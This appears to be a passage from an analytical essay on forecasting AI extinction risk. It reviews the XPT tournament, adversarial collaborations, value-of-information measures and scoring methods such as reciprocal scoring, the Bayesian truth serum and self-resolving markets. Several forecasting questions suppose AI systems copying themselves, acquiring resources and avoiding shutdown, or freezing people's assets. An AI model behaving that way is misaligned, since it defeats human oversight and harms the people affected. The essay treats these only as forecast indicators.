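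The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median estimates, across all causes, as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. It says that the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. As ratios, however, the two gaps are similar. A reader of the announcement quotes the experts' median for extinction from nuclear war as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, and for AI the ratio is about eight. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is, rather than about AI.

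The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI exceeded the superforecasters' by the largest ratio for the nearest date. It was 200 times as high for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%), 37 times for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and eight times for 2100. Because both estimates for 2030 are so low, humanity's survival to that date will barely favour either group.

Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even among the most active participants. Several participants have explained why they thought it failed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions and asked everyone to work on at least 15. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He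 also noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the people he dealt with, though they were only a small fraction of the 169 participants.

Others described the work in comments beneath the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. His team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and they often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another participant doubted that anyone changes their mind in written comment threads. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

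### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. (The institute's count is higher than McCluskey's, probably because many questions asked about several dates.) The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a score that would rank at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

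Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Three of the questions were about tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. A fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025.

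| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results all reflect the same advance in language models, so they are not independent. If we count them as one test, they favour the experts by roughly 3 to 1. Treating them as independent would raise that to about 65 to 1.

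The experts lost their advantage on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. If specialists simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, they would do better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on hydrogen, as happened here. The AI results alone are therefore some evidence that the experts understand AI better, but not proof.

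Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the step from the 50th to the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, and no evidence that it beat the trend method.

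The accuracy of these simple methods does not carry over to extinction risk. They did at least as well as individual superforecasters on the resolved questions, but both would put the chance of extinction at zero, an estimate nobody would defend.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. For each long-run risk it examined, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. It also sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent link between accuracy and any view of the long run. It concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

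This conclusion seems right, but the result is weaker than it sounds. Even if all 169 participants entered the calculation, chance alone could produce a correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15. For the 30 AI experts who forecast AI catastrophe, the range would be about −0.38 to 0.38, so a moderate correlation among them could go unnoticed.

Luck in the accuracy scores also makes a correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates harder to detect. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, and the rest is luck on these particular questions. Measuring skill by the scores would then multiply the correlation by √0.25, or one half. A true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and a study of 169 people would detect it only about half the time.

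The 38 questions also overlap, as the four AI results do. If scores on any two of them had a correlation of 0.1, all 38 would provide only about as much information as eight independent questions.

A correlation of zero could even hide two real effects that cancel out. People who expect the world to change slowly do well on questions where little happened, and they probably give low estimates of extinction risk. The AI questions favor people who expected rapid progress, and those people probably give higher estimates. Separate correlations for the AI questions would help show whether this is happening, though each would rest on even fewer questions.

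A larger problem is that even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and extinction estimates would prove little. Suppose the most accurate participants had all put extinction from AI below 0.1%. We would know what good short-run forecasters believe, but not whether they are right. To conclude that they are, we would have to assume that people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over 78, and no number of short-run questions can test that assumption.

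*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises a 2023 study in which Tetlock and co-authors scored forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics. On at least some types of question, experts looking 25 years ahead were more accurate than a simple extrapolation from past frequencies. They were also much less accurate than over two years or less. So expert knowledge can still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, which many sceptics of long-range forecasting would not have expected. But 25 years is less than a third of the time from the XPT to 2100, and the study covered politics, where forecasters can start from past frequencies. Rosenberg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how far accuracy falls over longer periods.

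Astral Codex Ten noticed a similar divide in the XPT. When a question had many past cases to draw on, as with World Health Organization declarations of health emergencies, experts and superforecasters used those cases in much the same way and gave similar answers. They disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war. Forecasters' track records come mostly from questions of the first kind, on which the two groups already agree.

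### How much should one answer change an estimate?

Morris notes that on many of the XPT's short-run questions, people who disagreed strongly about extinction expected the same results, so the answers could not show which side was right about 2100. Researchers at the institute therefore began to measure, before anyone knows the answer to a question, how useful that question is.

Their measure, the value of information, is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to improve her estimate of the final outcome. Let U be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and let C be an event that people can observe by 2030. In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, a forecaster puts U at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will by 2030 show that they can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and if they do, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if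 they do not follows from coherence, because the two possible estimates must average out at the one she holds today:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%, so x = 15.7%

She therefore expects to move up by 8 points or down by 4.3, an average change of 5.6 points. The institute scores these moves with the logarithmic rule, which gives more weight to a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% than to one from 15% to 15.1%. If her new estimate is r and her old one was p, the expected gain from using the new one is

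D(r) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

This is the penalty that a forecaster who believes r would expect for still reporting p. Here D is 0.0184 for the rise to 28% and 0.0061 for the fall to 15.7%, so

value of information = 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 = 0.0104

A perfect oracle that told her today whether the catastrophe will happen would give her an expected gain of −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8), or 0.500. The expected gain from the question about copying and shutdown is about 2% of that. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this was typical of the questions the worried participants ranked highly.

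### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

That finding comes from a follow-up to the XPT in April and May 2023. The institute recruited two groups of 11 people. Those in the first group, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The institute expected those in the second, more worried group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. It found the worried group mostly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Researchers call this an adversarial collaboration, because people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

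The format addressed several complaints about the XPT. Participants discussed one subject for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant spoke by video with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's view. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Astral Codex Ten had suggested that many XPT forecasters might never have properly encountered the arguments about AI. This follow-up is moderate evidence that unfamiliarity with those arguments was not the main cause of the disagreement.

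The estimates hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six people in the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public responded after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 events that might change people's minds, and the group made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage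 points to 21.5.

Probability theory explains part of this. A coherent forecaster expects new evidence to leave her estimate unchanged on average, as the example with 28% and 15.7% shows. So a sceptic at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%. Now suppose two people agree on how likely a short-run event is. Once they learn whether it happened, the gap between their risk estimates, in percentage points, can't be smaller on average than it is today. A question is expected to bring their estimates closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is and roughly agree about what it would mean for the risk.

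Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which Alice puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they learned whether the growth had happened, they would almost agree on the probability of extinction.

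The real participants differed on both points. The median worried participant gave METR's finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the worried group's would be 25%. The tenfold rise is a serious change for a sceptic, but it would leave the two groups almost as far apart in percentage points as before.

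Some of the most informative questions were about other people's opinions. The worried participants' median estimate would fall to 6% if respected AI safety researchers became less worried, and would otherwise be about 32%. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. Giving weight to other people's opinions can be sensible, because a colleague who changes her mind has probably seen new evidence. But someone has to react to the evidence first, and if every sceptic waits for the others to change their minds, the group can hold its position for a long time without any member having a fresh reason to.

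Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030. A question about AI coding was worth less than 0.5% of the oracle to the worried group and nothing to the sceptics. The XPT's resolved questions included some about scores on language-model tests, which are the same kind of evidence. The superforecasters were badly wrong about those scores, but their views on extinction may not have depended much on them.

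Hadshar's figures support the same conclusion. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to replace human labour cheaply, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with their 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The AI experts who answered gave 6%, compared with 2%. So even if both groups were certain of AGI by 2070, their medians would still differ by a factor of six. The increases may be partly due to wording, because the new question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

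The two sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed far more about the distant future than about this century. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic who expects trouble in the twenty-fifth century therefore has little reason to change her mind because of what happens in 2030.

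### Asking experts for better questions

Perhaps the participants had not found the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically, interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named an event that might happen by about 2030 and would change that estimate, then a later event that would change it further. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what follows. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their events led to a top-ranked question.

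The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each answer would change their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular suitable questions about AI on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions that resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For 2050 and 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

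Even with a ninefold difference, the values are small. The best platform question was worth 0.28% of what an oracle could tell the average judge. The best question from the interviews, worth 6.3%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. The best question for 2030, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year, or keep at least 5% of its voters out of a national election.

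Both of these events would be disasters in themselves, which limits their use as warnings. The measure includes how likely an event is and how much it would change a forecaster's mind, but not how much time she would have left to act. An event in 2029 that everyone recognises as alarming might therefore score well even if it came too late to act on.

The evidence for the method is also limited. Only eight people judged most of the questions, all of them fairly sceptical about AI, and they made some of their judgements in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues report weak evidence that the experts preferred other questions, especially ones about whether developers can make advanced AI share human aims. The same question may therefore not persuade both sides.

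However many people supply the numbers, the value of information measures only how much a forecaster thinks an answer would teach her. If she is wrong about how AI could cause extinction, she may rank a worthless question first and then update confidently in the wrong direction. Her 28% and 15.7% are conditional estimates of an existential catastrophe, and nobody can score them any more than the original 20%. More modestly, researchers can check whether people change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as the questions resolve in 2030, which would at least catch forecasters who name a decisive test and then ignore the result.

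Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened this exercise to the public. It invites forecasts on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 and on four of the most informative indicators. It also invites forecasts of how likely that reduction would be given each indicator.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

The XPT's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The one most relevant to AI is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either way, the answer concerns how soon AGI arrives, and most participants already expected it by 2100.

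Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. There are also questions on global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, and the share of electricity from the sun and wind. Another is how many health emergencies will kill at least 10,000 people, and both groups expected about two. Many of these quantities move slowly, so forecasters may again find it hard to beat a simple trend and may again finish close together.

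With the 2030 answers, researchers will be able to check whether the people who were most accurate over two or three years were also the most accurate over eight, which they could not do with the first 38. If so, the case for relying on track records would be stronger, at least for questions of this kind. Otherwise, there would be little reason to expect short-run skill to last until 2100. The organisers plan another comparison in 2050.

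Eight years is a long wait in a field that moves as fast as AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a panel of experts who would make repeated predictions about AI progress. Repeated forecasts allow researchers to see who corrects an error early, whereas the XPT recorded only what people thought in 2022. A forecaster who gave AI a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 and then sharply revised her view of AI has shown a different kind of skill from one who made the same mistake and changed nothing. Researchers still couldn't tell from either forecaster's record whether her estimate of extinction risk is correct.

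## Can forecasters be scored against one another?

An organiser who cannot wait for an outcome can compare each forecast with other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed recruiting people with strong track records and splitting them into two groups that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and each person earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. The XPT's organisers used rewards of this kind for questions about dates after 2030.

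Reciprocal scoring avoids two of the problems with scoring extinction forecasts. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as both groups have answered, so forecasters no longer do best by reporting zero. She also doesn't need a long series of trials to compare forecasters. If the other group's median is 3%, a forecaster who said 2% came closer to it than one who said 0.1%. But she still can't tell whether 3% is close to the true probability.

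Scoring forecasters on how well they guess one another's answers resembles a newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. The winning faces need not be the prettiest. Karger and colleagues therefore had to explain why forecasters scored this way would research the question itself.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

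In one example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a large prize if their answers match, and nothing otherwise.

An equilibrium is a set of answers in which nobody can win more by changing only her own. If all three answer 0, anyone who switched to 500 million would lose the prize, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if all three answer 100 million, or if all three answer 500 million. The organiser wants the answer that takes the most work, but she can't specify it because she doesn't know the number.

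Karger and colleagues add assumptions to exclude equilibria in which forecasters do less work. They assume that Anna always does the full work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person in the tournament does so, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume everyone believes that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by answering 500 million, and the paper concludes that this is the only equilibrium left.

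Bob in fact needs to expect effort from Charlie as well as from Anna. If Charlie answers 0, Bob wins nothing whatever he does, so he has no reason to do the work. Charlie is in the same position if Bob answers 0. In a real tournament the requirement is stricter, because the target is a median. If 24 members of a group answer 0 and Anna answers 500 million, the median is 0. Forecasters must therefore expect most of the other group to work hard. That seems a reasonable expectation of people who care about their reputation as forecasters, but less so of people filling in an online survey.

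### When is an honest report the best one?

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's report, and f̄ the average of everyone's reports. (Their actual tournaments use the median, so that a few wild answers don't matter.) The forecaster wants to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e)

where α is how much she cares about being right, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of making an effort e. Her best report is a weighted average:

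f = (α × her own estimate of θ + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π)

The paper leaves out the division by α + π, but the formula gives an average only with it.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and expects other forecasters to average 3%. If she cares equally about being right and winning the prize, she should report 1.69%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she should report 2.74%. The organiser does not learn her actual estimate in either case.

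In the model, forecasters report honestly because a forecaster's best guess of the truth is always also her best guess of the others' average. This is because each forecaster's only information is one piece of evidence, which equals the truth plus a random error with variance 1/e, and the errors are independent and average out to zero.

A larger prize also gives a forecaster reason to put in more effort. If everyone reports honestly, her expected loss is (α + π)/e + C(e), where e is her effort. If C(e) rises by the same amount with each unit of effort, quadrupling α + π doubles the effort that minimizes her expected loss.

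A forecaster's own estimate differs from her prediction of the other group's median when she knows that the other group disagrees with her, as the XPT's experts and superforecasters knew after months of debate. An organiser could ask for both numbers but could score only the prediction, so the scoring would not reward anyone for taking care over her own estimate.

### A test on questions with known answers

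Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon resolve. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people on Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, people gave a best estimate (their 50th percentile) and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were.

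The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen by lottery would win.

| | Control | Reciprocal scoring | Brier scoring |
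|---|---|---|---|
| People | 433 | 428 | 423 |
| Median error of best estimates | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
| Median error across all five percentiles | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Median minutes spent | 37 | 44 | 41 |
| Median sources consulted per question | 1 | 1.35 | 1.5 |

Errors are scaled so that the control group's mean is zero, and lower is better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its mean. On best estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and better than no incentive (p = 0.001). Across all five percentiles, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03) but still better than no incentive.

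This is good evidence that people will work to predict other people's forecasts, but weaker evidence that the two methods are equally accurate. If we compare means instead of medians, reciprocal scoring improved on the control group by 0.12 and Brier scoring by 0.18. The 95% range for the reciprocal scoring figure is about −0.01 to 0.25, which includes both no benefit and a larger benefit than Brier scoring gave.

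The choice of panel matters more. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that participants in the study predicted the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, whom they may have believed to be much better than themselves, instead of two similar groups predicting each other. The superforecasters were more accurate, with a median error of −0.87. They were also competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, which gave them a financial reason to be right that nobody can give a panel when the question is about extinction.

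### Two teams forecast the effects of COVID-19 policies

In a second study, two separate teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters each did predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, team members forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or either of two combinations of policies. Nobody can observe the same year both with and without a policy, so the policy forecasts could never be checked against real outcomes.

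The teams ranked the policies in similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save the fewest.

Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. The forecasters had ranked restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures, and a study of European regions found the same. But they had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

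In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. An error that size would matter little for extinction, where estimates differ by factors of eight or more. But the model predicts the largest distortions when forecasters expect the other team to disagree with them, and these forecasters had no obvious reason to expect that.

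### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people according to other people's answers. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer.

Let xⱼ be the share of people who choose answer j, and yⱼ the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. A person who chooses answer k, and predicts a share pⱼ for each answer j, scores

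ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

The first term rewards her for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero if she predicts every share exactly.

Suppose the question is whether AI has more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Everyone predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, on the first term, and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

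The formula favours honesty because people who reason by Bayes' rule treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the arguments about AI worrying will expect more people to be worried than an unworried person would. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than people predict on average, and thinks she will score best by answering "yes". The same reasoning applies to "no".

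A related method picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted. If we ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, and the method picks the right answer even if most people are wrong. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting among the subjects where researchers have applied these ideas.

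The Philadelphia example works because some people know the answer and understand the mistake others make. In the dispute about AI, each side thinks it understands the other's mistake, and at least one of them is wrong.

The truth serum also needs many respondents who start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, but Lehmann notes that starting beliefs often differ greatly in practice. Honesty is also not the only equilibrium, because every score would stay the same if everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions.

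### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can settle without anyone knowing the outcome. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and replace the latest one with their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome.

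Let q be a participant's forecast, q′ the one before it, and r the final one. She earns

r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

In a market scored against its own final forecast, a trader earns money if she moves the forecast closer to the final one, as measured by the logarithmic score. Suppose she raises the forecast from 1% to 3%. She earns 0.013 if the market closes at 3% and loses 0.009 if it closes at 1%. Someone who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing, so participants can't make money by all repeating the same number. This market can settle within days, unlike one that pays out only to survivors.

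A participant might try to mislead later participants, who see her forecast and may adjust theirs towards it. To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last few participants a flat fee and score everyone else against a final forecast made at least k steps later. By then, so many others have added evidence that no earlier participant can expect to influence that forecast much. They prove that if k is large enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to forecast honestly.

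The value of k depends on how good the participants' evidence is. If each participant has one private clue, a formula in the paper implies that the following values of k are enough to keep the final forecast a participant expects within 0.1 percentage points of her honest estimate.

| How often each clue points the right way | Later participants needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 71 |
| 55% | 919 |

The market therefore needs more people when each person knows less, and evidence about extinction is probably closer to the second row. The clues must also be independent of one another once we know the outcome. If a thousand people have read the same few books on AI risk, their clues are not all independent.

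Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call for tests on questions with and without answers. They also warn that tail probabilities may be hard to obtain this way when the size of an outcome has a heavy-tailed distribution, and that errors could be catastrophic.

### Do these methods work on real people?

In the May 2025 version of his review, Lehmann examined more than 25 such methods and called the evidence for them "sparse and weak". He does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. His main complaint is that they are complicated, and people can't respond to an incentive if they don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

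In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, researchers don't explain the scoring formula. They tell people only that honest answers will earn the most, and this does make people more honest. In one experiment, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give 77% of their earnings, while people making a real donation gave 44%. A third group, asked the hypothetical question after being told that honesty would pay best, said 47%. But people who trusted that claim would have answered the same way whatever formula the researchers used, so the experiment does little to test the formula. Skilled forecasters would probably want to see the rules used to score them.

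In another experiment, researchers showed people exactly how a simple form of peer prediction would pay them, and had them play repeatedly. The players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than the truth. People who received a fixed payment were more honest. Lehmann adds that this game favoured the fixed payment because reporting the truth took no effort. Forecasting does take effort, which a fixed payment doesn't reward.

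The most relevant recent test is a 2025 study in which Pavel Atanasov and others used proxy scoring on forecasts of low-probability events. Proxy scoring treats a combination of everyone's forecasts, such as the average, as if it were the outcome. According to Lehmann, forecasts made under proxy scoring were significantly more accurate than those made with no incentive, and about as accurate as those made under Brier scoring. That is encouraging, because earlier tests mostly avoided rare events. But the researchers could measure accuracy only because they could check the forecasts against something besides other forecasts.

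### An error that everyone shares

The main objection to all these methods is that an error doesn't affect anyone's score if everyone makes it. Let f be a forecaster's report and m the other group's median, and suppose that some shared mistake adds b to every report. Her penalty is

((f + b) − (m + b))² = (f − m)²

When forecasters are scored against one another, an error b that they all share cancels out of the scores, however large it is. Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't remove it from their estimates. The model of reciprocal scoring excludes shared errors by assuming that everyone's evidence is unbiased, and the model of the self-resolving market does so by assuming that the clues are independent given the outcome.

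The COVID-19 study shows how this can happen. The two teams largely agreed about which policies would work best, but their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If each team's median was close to the combined figure, a forecaster could have earned nearly the full prize for a 2020 forecast that was about 100,000 deaths too low. The researchers discovered the error by comparing the forecast with the number of deaths counted after the year ended.

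Forecasters can share a very large error and still score well against one another. Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute had split its college graduates at random into two groups. The groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction from AI would probably have matched closely, near 2% when given as percentages and near 1 in 30 million when given as "1 in X". Both groups would have scored well under reciprocal scoring in either format, although at least one of those two figures must be badly wrong.

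With small probabilities, the squared gap can even reward forecasters for making the same error. A forecaster who reports 6% when the other group's median is 3% receives a penalty of 0.0009. If everyone divides their estimates by ten, the penalty falls to 0.000009. An organiser who pays a fixed amount per point would therefore pay both groups more for agreeing on lower numbers. She can avoid this by comparing the logarithms of the estimates or by giving prizes for rank, but neither method would penalise a tenfold error that everyone shares.

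These scores measure effort and the use of shared information, not whether the estimates are correct. A forecaster who ignores a well-known report will probably score badly, and so will one who has found a real flaw in it that everyone else has missed. A good score is therefore not a reason to believe a forecaster's estimate, though a poor one may be a reason to examine her reasoning.

### How the designers reply

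Karger and colleagues anticipated several of these problems, including that a forecaster who thinks the other group is biased will report what she expects it to say instead of what she believes. They reply that she has little reason to expect bias if the organiser recruits only people with strong track records, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question.

That calibration comes from questions about events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who also helped to develop reciprocal scoring, wrote *False Dichotomy Alert* with Lu. They explain that the tournaments that identified the superforecasters used questions to which experts had given a 10% to 90% chance. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They also say that nobody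 has tested the methods on extreme risks, and that neither they nor their critics know how rare an event must be before the benefit runs out. This seems a fair statement of the uncertainty, but it means that the reply about track records gives little support to a probability like 0.38%. The experiment of June 2021 doesn't provide that support either, because its questions resolved within a month and participants could look up past values for each one.

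A forecaster who knows something unusual may also leave it out of the forecast because the other group won't know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but if each has a 1% chance, it is about 60%. The person who finds it must also persuade enough colleagues to move the median. Large teams therefore work for facts that are hard to find but easy to recognise, and less well for an unfamiliar argument about AI.

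They suggest discouraging laziness and cheating by choosing people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to the discussion, giving prizes for good written reasons, and keeping team membership secret. These precautions are sensible, and the first experiment gives some reason to think people will do the work, but none of them addresses a mistake that careful and honest people all make.

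### When a published median becomes the answer

People who want to match one another look for something they all know. In Lehmann's example, two players win a game by writing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will write just "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. In the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, the shared knowledge is the answer they would find after a quick web search. On a question about extinction, the most widely known fact may be the median from the last survey.

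The model of Karger and colleagues leaves this out, because its forecasters share no information. Suppose instead that every forecaster has seen an earlier median and considers it as reliable as the evidence she could gather herself. Solving the model again with this change shows that a forecaster should give her own evidence a weight of α/(2α + π) and the median the rest. The last column of the table assumes that the earlier median was 3% and that new evidence points to 0.5%.

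| Size of the prize (π) compared with concern for truth (α) | Weight on own evidence | Value of a little more research, compared with no prize | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 50% | 100% | 1.75% |
| Equal | 33% | 89% | 2.17% |
| Nine times as large | 9% | 33% | 2.77% |

Each forecaster relies on the old median partly because she expects the others to, and a larger prize makes her rely on it more. Under these assumptions, a larger prize also makes research less worthwhile, the opposite of the original model's result. The new average would then seem to confirm the earlier 3%, although the evidence pointed to a figure one-sixth as high.

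An organiser can reduce this problem by hiding forecasts until everyone has answered. In the COVID-19 study, people worked alone for the first four days and could see group forecasts only after that. But an organiser can't hide the medians of past surveys, which have been in the news for years.

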